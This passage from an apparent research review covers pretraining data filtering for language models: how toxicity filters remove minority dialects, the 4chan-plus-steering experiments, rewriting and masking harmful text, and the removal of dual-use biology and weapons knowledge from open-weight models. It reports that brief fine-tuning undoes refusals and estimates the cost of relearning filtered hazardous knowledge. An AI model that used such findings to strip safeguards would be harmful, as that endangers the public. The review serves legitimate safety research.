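Because pretraining is expensive, each filter produced only one model, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the results. Removing the Pile's chat logs, emails and subtitles, which make up about 1% of its text, gives a sense of how large such differences are. It moved the scores for individual types of question by up to 3.7% in either direction, and the average by 0.4%. A claim that a filter helped biomedical questions but hurt questions about Wikipedia therefore deserves some doubt. The decline in the average as the filter threshold dropped from 0.9 to 0.3 is more convincing, because it grew at every step.

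The experiment tested the toxicity and quality filters at only one model size. A larger model could plausibly learn more from a small amount of remaining toxic text, or lose less knowledge when a filter removes some pages, but the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

A more serious problem is that Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to select the text to remove and to score the results. A model might learn to avoid whatever Perspective flags, including harmless text, and would then score as less toxic than a person would judge it. They add that Jigsaw can change the classifier at any time, so other researchers may be unable to reproduce the scores.

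In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind had already tested this concern with human raters. They trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on C4, filtered at Perspective thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. By Perspective's scores, the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 28%, 20% and 17%. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per model, and their average toxicity ratings fell roughly in step with Perspective's scores.

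Individual scores were much less reliable. Raters found far fewer toxic continuations among those Perspective scored above 0.75 than the scores implied, and after the strongest measures, most of the flagged ones were false alarms. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A heavily filtered model is therefore probably less toxic than Perspective indicates. A developer who keeps tightening the filter to improve the score will also increasingly remove harmless text.

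The model trained on 22% of C4 predicted ordinary web text only about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, which was less than a third of its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The largest rise in loss, 34%, was on the pages most likely to be toxic, which is partly the intended effect, but loss also rose by 7% on the least toxic pages. Raters noticed little difference in whether the model's text was grammatical, made sense or fitted the prompt.

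Filtering the model's output did better on the automatic test than filtering its training text. Welbl and colleagues took the unfiltered model, sampled up to four continuations for each prompt, and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. With this check, 5% of harmless prompts led to a toxic continuation, compared with 17% for the strictest training filter. The check takes up to four times as much compute per answer, and a user who has a copy of the model can skip it. But a company that runs its own chatbot can use it without retraining the model or removing any of its knowledge.

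### Pages that a word list deletes

The average scores above don't show whose writing the filters remove. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied C4's word blocklist, which Bender and colleagues had criticised. The list was originally compiled to keep certain words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 without the list and examined the documents it had deleted.

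They estimated each document's dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misclassify the dialect of a web page, but that seems unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference. Only 0.07% of the finished corpus was in African American English. Without the blocklist, the share would have been about 0.11%, so the list worsened a shortage that would have existed anyway.

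In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Words for sexual orientations were more strongly associated with deletion than words for race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage and relationships.

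The list was also more likely to delete long documents. It removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so deleted documents averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and surviving ones 430. This is probably because a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word. A single obscenity in a court judgment or a long interview is enough to remove the whole document, and documents of that length are often the ones a developer most wants to keep.

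### What deletion does to a model

Welbl and colleagues, unlike Dodge and colleagues, trained models on filtered text and measured how well they predicted writing by and about different groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for women rose more. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. The filter therefore created differences that the unfiltered model did not have. It also widened the gap between tweets in African American English, which had a loss of 5.53 before filtering, and White-aligned tweets, which had a loss of 4.77.

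Differences in loss can greatly understate this kind of damage. Suppose a filter on a model's output accepts each text with a probability of at least ε. Welbl and colleagues proved that the loss per token on a document of n tokens can then rise by no more than

−(ln ε) / n

If a filter let through only a quarter of texts about actresses but all texts about anything else, the loss on a 100-token text about an actress would rise by at most 0.014 per token. That increase is too small to notice, even though the model would write about actresses only about a quarter as often. The proof covers filters on output, but Welbl and colleagues warn that small differences in loss don't prove that training filters are fair either.

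When the researchers prompted the strictest model with tweets, 22% of prompts in African American English led to at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic, compared with 14% of White-aligned prompts. Human raters, however, judged about 2% of the continuations to be toxic after prompts in African American English and about 4% after White-aligned prompts, a difference well within the margin of error. Some of the apparent difference in how models treat the two dialects therefore comes from the classifier used to score their output.

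Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, traced the problem to the labels that such classifiers learn from. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse. Abusive comments also often name the group they attack, so a classifier can learn to treat words such as "gay" or "Muslim" as signs of toxicity. Any filter trained on these labels will tend to remove harmless writing by and about the people abusers target.

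Xu and colleagues tested four methods of making the output of GPT-2, an already trained OpenAI model, less toxic, rather than filtering a pretraining corpus. The methods included further training on harmless comments and steering the model with a classifier as it generated text. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets (an increase in loss of about 0.7) and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority groups (about 1.5). Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

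The sizes of these effects don't carry over to pretraining filters, because the steering methods act on every word the model generates, and the classifiers were trained on news comments but tested on text from Twitter. But as in Welbl and colleagues' experiment with a real training filter, the gap between groups widened as the measures became stronger.

### Seven filters on recent web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied which people are mentioned in the text that filters remove. They took five samples from a web crawl of August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents, and used software to find people's names. They matched the names to a database of 10.8 million people that they had built mainly from Wikidata, a public database related to Wikipedia. The database records each person's gender and origin, and the researchers sorted people into Western and "post-colonial", a group that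 includes ethnic minorities in Western countries. An average sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people. The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase, a list of hateful words | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
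| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality, modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, modelled on recommended web pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters against harmful text systematically make women less visible. The rates support this for the blocklist and two of the classifiers, but the effect on the whole corpus is slight, and it matters much less than women's low share of mentions before filtering. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering and about 21.2% after C4's blocklist. The quality filters, which removed far more text, raised the share to about 22% and 25%.

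Some of the difference between men and women also reflects the subject matter. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. Many developers want to delete pornographic pages, regardless of whom the pages name. As Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge, such deletions are not necessarily harmful, but they do change which women appear in a model's training text.

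The method counts only named people who are prominent enough to appear in a public database. It can't detect the removal of forum posts by unknown people, or of a page that discusses gay men without naming any, and those were the main losses that Dodge and colleagues found. Stranisci and Hardmeier also didn't train any models, so their figures describe only the text, not how models trained on it would behave.

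### The case for better classifiers

Developers can reply that these losses come from bad filters, not from filtering itself. Welbl and colleagues wrote that less biased classifiers might avoid the trade-off. Developers can also reduce the losses with existing classifiers by raising the threshold for deletion. Welbl and colleagues' strictest threshold, 0.05, deleted pages that Perspective rated as up to 95% likely to be harmless. At a threshold of 0.8, in the 2024 samples, Perspective removed almost equal shares of all four groups, although it also removed very little.

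The best evidence for better classifiers comes from the GPT-4o prompt that Mendu and colleagues wrote to separate pages that promote harm from pages that merely discuss it. On pages labelled by their experts, the prompt caught 79% of the toxic ones and 87% of its flags were correct, compared with 51% and 80% for Perspective. For every 100 toxic pages, the prompt therefore caught 28 more than Perspective did, while each wrongly flagged about 12 or 13 harmless pages. Running GPT-4o on a whole corpus would be expensive, so the researchers also trained a small classifier to imitate it, which reproduced the prompt's labels fairly well.

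The advantage did not hold everywhere. On a public set of short texts from OpenAI, the prompt caught 91% of the toxic texts and Perspective caught 55%. But the prompt also wrongly flagged about 35 harmless texts for every 100 toxic ones, while Perspective wrongly flagged about 12. Among web pages, both the prompt and its imitator had the most trouble with those that report hateful statements without endorsing them. News about racism often includes such statements, so a filter of this kind could still remove a lot of text about minorities.

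Mendu and colleagues did not test the prompt on different dialects or train a model on the text it kept. Their results show that, on at least one set of web pages, a classifier can catch more toxic pages without raising more false alarms. They do not show whether the remaining false alarms still fall mainly on the same groups. A classifier can improve on average and still misclassify text in a dialect that makes up less than a thousandth of the corpus. To test this directly, researchers could filter one corpus with an old and a new classifier, remove the same amount of text each time, and compare how well models trained on the two filtered versions handle African American English.

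Outsiders can rarely check whose writing commercial developers' filters delete. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones disclose less about filtering than those from a few years earlier. Several describe it in a sentence or two, and they found no mention of filtering for harmful text in others, such as the DeepSeek-V3 report. One exception is Dolma, an open corpus whose developers published their filters and tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.

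## Keeping toxic text: models trained on posts from 4chan

A toxicity filter makes a base model less toxic but also worse at recognising abuse. Few people now use a base model without post-training, and if post-training works better on a model trained on a lot of abuse, keeping toxic text in the corpus could make the resulting assistant less toxic. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, to a model's pretraining text.

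### Why a rare concept is hard to suppress

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activations lie in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers can find the direction for toxicity by training a probe, a simple classifier that separates activations for toxic texts from those for harmless ones.

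Activation steering uses such a direction to change what the model writes without changing its parameters. At every token, the software shifts the activations a fixed distance away from toxicity, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the shifted activations. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and tried three steering strengths.

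Steering can do damage because a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions overlap. Let t and u be vectors of length one for toxicity and an unrelated concept. A shift of size α away from toxicity then moves the activations along u by

α |t · u|

If the two directions are at right angles, the overlap |t · u| is zero and the shift does not affect the other concept. If the overlap is 0.8, a shift of 10 units moves the other concept by 8. Li and colleagues argue that the more often a concept appears in training, the less its direction overlaps with those of other concepts. Steering a model away from abuse should therefore disrupt other concepts more if its training text contained little abuse.

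They demonstrated the effect in a tiny model that had to represent 12 features in four dimensions. As they added examples of a rare feature, its largest overlap with any other feature fell, but only towards about 0.8, the level of the common features. Some overlap was unavoidable, since no arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions can keep every overlap below about 0.43. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that rarity makes overlap worse, but not the stronger claim that a model can suppress a common concept cleanly. Because space is limited, making the direction for one concept clearer can also crowd the others.

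### Adding 4chan posts to C4

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0 to 25% of the mixture, in steps of 5%. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each.

The researchers prompted the models with 3,000 texts from each of two test sets. Toxigen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. Perspective scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100. The researchers used cross-entropy loss on ordinary web text to measure how much each intervention damaged the model. In the table, "clean" means trained on C4 alone.

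| Later measure | Toxigen, clean | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
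| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without later steps to reduce toxicity, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic, as expected. With weak steering, the same model scored 16.3 on Toxigen at a loss of 2.65. The clean model scored 19.8 even with strong steering, which raised its loss to 2.88.

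The result for preference training matters more in practice because developers commonly use that method. Preference training lowered the Toxigen score to 27.5 in the model with 4chan posts, compared with 38.9 in the clean model, and the gap was wider on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan posts did little to improve the results of supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers.

The 4chan model's advantage under steering is less consistent across the two tests. On RealToxicityPrompts, medium steering of the 4chan model gave a score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88, so the two were about equal. The 4chan model did much better on Toxigen, possibly because Li and colleagues fitted their probes to Toxigen texts.

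The losses also fit the proposed mechanism less well than the toxicity scores do. If a well-learned concept overlaps less with others, steering at a given strength should do less damage to the 4chan model, but medium and strong steering raised its loss about twice as much as the clean model's. Strong steering brought its loss to 3.23, raising perplexity on ordinary text from about 14 to 25. Training on 4chan posts made each step of steering remove more toxicity, and weak steering did this with almost no increase in loss. With strong steering, loss rose by about 0.013 in both models for each point removed from the Toxigen score.

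Steering worked best with 10% 4chan posts. Above that share, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model, while their ability to recognise toxic text kept improving. The overlap argument doesn't explain this reversal. The direct evidence for a clearer concept of toxicity is also modest, since probes were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan posts than in the clean one. But the gain was larger among the best heads, which are the ones steering uses.

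The 4chan posts had no visible effect on general ability. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 51 or 52% for every mixture, and accuracy on MMLU ranged from 31.2 to 32.8%. Random guessing on MMLU gets 25%, so these models' scores had little room to fall.

The experiment had no control with the same amount of harmless forum text, so some of the benefit could have come from informal writing rather than abuse. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued pretraining an Olmo model on Reddit text and found that toxic sentences helped it recognise toxicity but harmless ones did not. They didn't test steering, but their result makes it more likely that the abuse itself was responsible for the benefit.

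Although C4 is described as "clean", 5% of its documents scored above 0.9 for toxicity in Longpre and colleagues' experiment. So the comparison Li and colleagues made was between an ordinary web corpus and the same corpus plus 4chan. They did not test whether filtering C4 further would make a model harder to steer, and whether to filter further is the decision most developers face.

### Larger models

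Li and colleagues tested only one model size. A 10% share of 4chan posts would be an enormous amount of abuse in a modern corpus, and a larger model might not need that much. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two names in a factual relation, such as a country and its largest city, appeared together in the training text. Models reliably formed a simple linear representation of a relation once its pairs had appeared together about 4,000 times on average in a model with 1 billion parameters, and about 1,000 times in one with 7 billion, regardless of when in training this happened. The researchers caution that they tested only three models. Toxicity is also not a factual relation, so the result may not apply to it.

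If the number of examples also matters more than their share for toxicity, a large corpus may already contain enough toxic text. The best mixture in the 4chan experiment included about 2.2 billion tokens of posts. That would be 0.1% of a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the size that Merullo and colleagues searched, and an imperfect filter could easily leave that much abuse in. If the share matters more, the developer would have to include 200 billion tokens of toxic text.

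Better steering can also reduce the side effects without changing the corpus. *GAPS* (2026) describes a method that adjusts only some dimensions of the activations, depending on the text. On Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, it preserved much more MMLU accuracy than earlier methods at the same level of toxicity, but on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, it made little difference to MMLU.

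A model can also learn to avoid toxic text without first becoming good at predicting it. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each training token raised the probability of toxic output. They selected 2% of the tokens and reversed the training objective for them, so that the model learned to make those tokens less likely. The table shows their results for a 1-billion-parameter model. Toxicity is the score, from 0 to 1, of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

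| Measure | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 18.7 |
| Preference training | 0.437 | 19.1 |
| Toxicity filter | 0.375 | 18.6 |
| Reversed objective | 0.118 | 22.2 |

In the untreated model, toxic words became likely partway through the layers, and preference training changed this only near the last layer. In the model with the reversed objective, their average probability stayed below 0.004 in every layer. This suggests that a model doesn't need to learn to imitate abuse, but it doesn't support deleting toxic text, because the method uses that text as a negative example. Coalson and colleagues did not test whether a filtered model responds less well to preference training, because they did not combine the two.

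### Would the argument extend to misinformation?

Li and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to other kinds of text that developers usually exclude. An experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests that it does not apply to all of them. Rathi and Radford removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered individual tokens, later training to refuse medical requests generalised better than it did in an unfiltered model.

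The 4chan approach seems poorly suited to misinformation. Abuse about different subjects shares words and tone, so one steering direction can cover much of it. False claims about a vaccine and about a capital city have little in common except that they are false, and a model can be steered away from them only if it has learned which claims are false. Adding 4chan posts to the training data teaches a model what abuse looks like, but adding copies of a myth makes the model more likely to treat the myth as true. The idea is not hopeless, since researchers first proposed this form of steering to make models more truthful.

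A reply can still be good after its insults are suppressed, but suppressing a false answer does not give the model the correct one. When asked for the capital of France, a model has to answer Paris as well as avoid Berlin. Later training on the correct capitals only partly repaired Tian and Rizoiu's models.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers can also rewrite a harmful page to keep its subject but change how it treats that subject. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this for models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used classifiers to score web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5. They had a Llama model rewrite pages with scores of 1 to 3 to explain their risks while keeping the information. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

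All the models then received the same post-training, which included refusals, followed by training on school mathematics problems. Right after post-training, the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The mathematics training, though unrelated to safety, undid much of this refusal behaviour in some models. The table gives the results after the mathematics training. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one before, and the benchmark scores cover only some of the mixtures.

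| Training text | Harmful requests the model complied with | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | – | – |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |
| + tags on harmful text | about 8% | – | – |

Deleting every page with a score above 0 made the model less safe than leaving the pages in, which fits the 4chan result. Rewriting made the model safer than either approach, but accounts for only about five points of the improvement over ordinary web text. Most of the rest came from the refusals, which teach the tested behaviour directly, and from the tags.

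The researchers inserted the tag, a special marker, at random points in harmful text. When the model generates an answer, the software considers several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. Adding tags only in post-training left the figure at about 30%. Unlike the warnings on false documents, which mostly failed, these tags were part of pretraining and the software used them when generating text.

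In a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) again found that training only on safe pages gave the least safe base model. Probes separated harmful from harmless text most clearly when the rewritten and tagged material was present from the start. But with ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those trained first on safe pages alone, for 20% or 60% of pretraining. A clearer concept of harm therefore made the output safer only when the software used that concept through the tags.

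It is uncertain whether rewriting harmful pages reduces a model's factual knowledge. Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, fell by about two points in the first set of experiments. In the follow-up, they rose from 6.0% with only safe pages to 12.7% with rewritten material from the start. Rewriting can remove facts, as in one published example where the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about a picture "from a long time ago", without the year or the city. But a classifier's false alarms do less harm here than in a filter, because a harmless page is paraphrased instead of removed.

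*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that deleting toxic sentences reduced bias more than rewriting them. In the small research corpus it used, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Rewriting them with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model slightly improved performance but barely reduced bias, possibly because the rewriting model introduced biases of its own. Deleting them reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much.

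Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a more forceful rewriting method in *Detoxification for LLM*. They trained a small model on hate speech and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the model doing the rewriting. Where the small model gave a word a much higher probability, they made the rewriting model less likely to use it. They then sampled several versions of each text and chose one for its low toxicity and similarity in meaning to the original.

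Before further training on the rewritten hate speech, GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 54% of prompts. Afterwards, it did so for 18%. The abstract gives the starting figure as 42%, but the detailed results list that figure for competing methods. When the training text was rewritten by instruction alone, without the small model, the figure was 48%.

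The output got worse. Its perplexity, measured with Llama 2, rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. MMLU accuracy fell by one point. For Llama 2 itself, perplexity rose from 7.5 to 18.4 and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can remove sarcasm and emotional force. They also trained existing models on a collection of hate speech instead of pretraining new ones on a mixed corpus, and did not compare rewriting with deletion. The experiment therefore shows that rewritten abuse can work as corrective training, but not that rewriting is a better way to prepare a corpus.

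### Labels and masking

It takes fewer resources to leave the text as it is and label it. Li and colleagues tested adding either a numerical toxicity score to each text or a sentence stating whether the text is toxic. When the model is used, the prompt specifies non-toxic text. Toxigen scores fell to 22.0 and 19.0 respectively, but RealToxicityPrompts scores were 28.3 and 30.1, only slightly below the clean model's 31.2. Loss rose to 2.71 and 2.73, perhaps because the labels make the training text less like ordinary writing.

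Wang and colleagues kept toxic sentences in the training text but excluded them from the loss. The model learns to predict the harmless text that follows an insult, but isn't trained to produce the insult. A model trained this way recognised toxicity better than one trained normally on the same Reddit text, and its output was much less toxic. Perplexity on general web text did not change. The toxic documents made up only about 5% of a late 4-billion-token stretch of training. Rathi and Radford used the same kind of masking throughout pretraining, but on medical text.

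Masking could be easier to extend to misinformation than rewriting. A rewriter that removes insults is supposed to preserve the meaning, but the meaning of a false medical claim is what makes it harmful, so a politer version would be just as false. Correcting the claim requires the right answer, whereas masking only requires someone to mark the false sentence, and the model could still learn from a refutation that follows it. But masking does not stop a model from learning a claim. When Wang and colleagues masked the names of invented authors, the model could still answer questions about them but rarely wrote the names.

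## Removing dangerous knowledge: biology filtering in open models

Filtering is more likely to work against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity, because a model must have learned a good deal of biology to give useful instructions for a biological weapon but needs no special knowledge to insult someone. The case for filtering is strongest with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A company can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but it can't control a downloaded copy, and a little further training is usually enough to undo a model's refusals.

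### Models that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on an ordinary corpus and the others on corpora without most of the text on dual-use biology, which is research that could help people develop either medicines or weapons.

The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which another model had extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main corpus, stayed in without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier identified which of the rest to delete. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training, because word searches need little compute and the classifier had little text to process.

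The researchers also tried the word list alone, deleting every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the main corpus, much of it probably harmless. On a set of labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones but also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. This was a hard test because many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that contained listed terms. When the classifier was used for the final decision, at a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of the main corpus.

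O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless, but people who can answer them are likely to have dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model saw each option separately, and the one it rated most likely counted as its answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions. The final stage in the table is the last 50 billion tokens of training, which included more scientific and instructional text.

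| Filter in the main stage, then in the final stage | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Word list, then word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages, then both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
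| Both stages, then word list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

All the filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept some of their advantage over guessing when the options were shown, perhaps because general biology helps to rule out wrong answers. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points. The rise in the general average is weak evidence that filtering helps, because each row is a single model and most of the largest increase came from one reading test.

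O'Brien and colleagues then trained the finished models further on papers about the removed subject. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also broke the post-training safeguards, but it did not bring back the filtered knowledge. The Wikipedia result matters because many companies train open models on their own documents with no bad intent.

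Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the original training text, and a later study put the computing cost of one such run at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues agree that compute is a weak barrier. They expect finding suitable text to be harder, and note that WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

### Why a fall of 2.9 points counts as a third

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a similar experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a 33% reduction. They first subtract the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

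(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

The subtraction makes sense. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k) / 4

The two scores then correspond to k values of 11.6% and 7.7%, meaning the model could answer about 12 questions in every 100 before filtering and about 8 afterwards.

The fall is larger than chance would explain, since each score has a margin of only 0.4 points. But the 33% figure is imprecise: if those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 44%. Chen and colleagues also chose the filter's threshold after trying several, which tends to make the chosen one look better than it is.

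The experiment also doesn't show what filtering would do to a strong model, because Anthropic's unfiltered model was weak. It scored below the 46% that always picking the longest answer gets on WMDP's biology questions. A model that scored 85% would drop to 65% if it lost the same third of its above-chance score, and would still be able to answer more than half of the questions.

On the same scale, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 35 to 50% of the model's advantage over guessing when it could see the answer options, and 84% or more when it couldn't. They removed up to 9% of its advantage on MMLU. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on their tests of harmless capabilities at the threshold they chose, although stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology.

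Their experiment also shows how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on the filtered text. They compared six kinds of classifier on documents that a model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm did best, slightly ahead of a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Filtering with the small model worked, but when the researchers added the Claude classifier as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

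### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A long article on farming may have one paragraph about a dangerous disease. A document filter must either delete the whole article or keep the paragraph. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted to keep knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

To label the tokens, they used a tool that breaks a larger model's activations into thousands of features, and had another model describe each feature. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to suitable neighbouring tokens to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a small classifier that takes little compute to run on the full corpus. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because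 "virus" can be a medical or a computer security term.

One token-filtering method excluded medical tokens from the loss during training but left them visible to the model. The other also replaced them with a placeholder. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, both methods did less damage to biology knowledge than filtering whole documents.

Replacing tokens slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold in a model of 1.8 billion parameters, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This means an unfiltered model could predict medical text equally well with one 7,000th of the training compute. The difference in loss is much smaller, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If it falls as the 0.05 power of compute, a common rough figure for language models, a 7,000-fold slowdown means a loss about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown one about 19% higher.

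Loss also tends to overstate the effect of token filtering, since the method directly stops the model from learning to predict the filtered tokens. The models' written answers are better evidence. After token filtering, correct answers to everyday medical questions became at least ten times rarer, while answers to other requests hardly changed. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while their biology scores fell slightly.

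When Rathi and Radford later trained the models to refuse medical questions, the one with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The models with token filtering did not have this problem. They could distinguish medicine from other subjects, though they were worse than an unfiltered model at distinguishing two branches of medicine. That is enough for a policy of refusing all medical questions, but not for one that permits some and forbids others.

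### Whether filtering works better in larger models

Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened steadily from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the range to 5 billion and filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language while keeping virology. Larger filtered models again fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on the removed subjects, but not on the others. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can learn from any text, while a larger model also learns facts specific to each subject, which it can't learn if the text containing them is filtered out.

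The same pattern appears in models that process proteins instead of words. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. The 36% figure is imprecise, with a range of 13% to 60%, and a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss.

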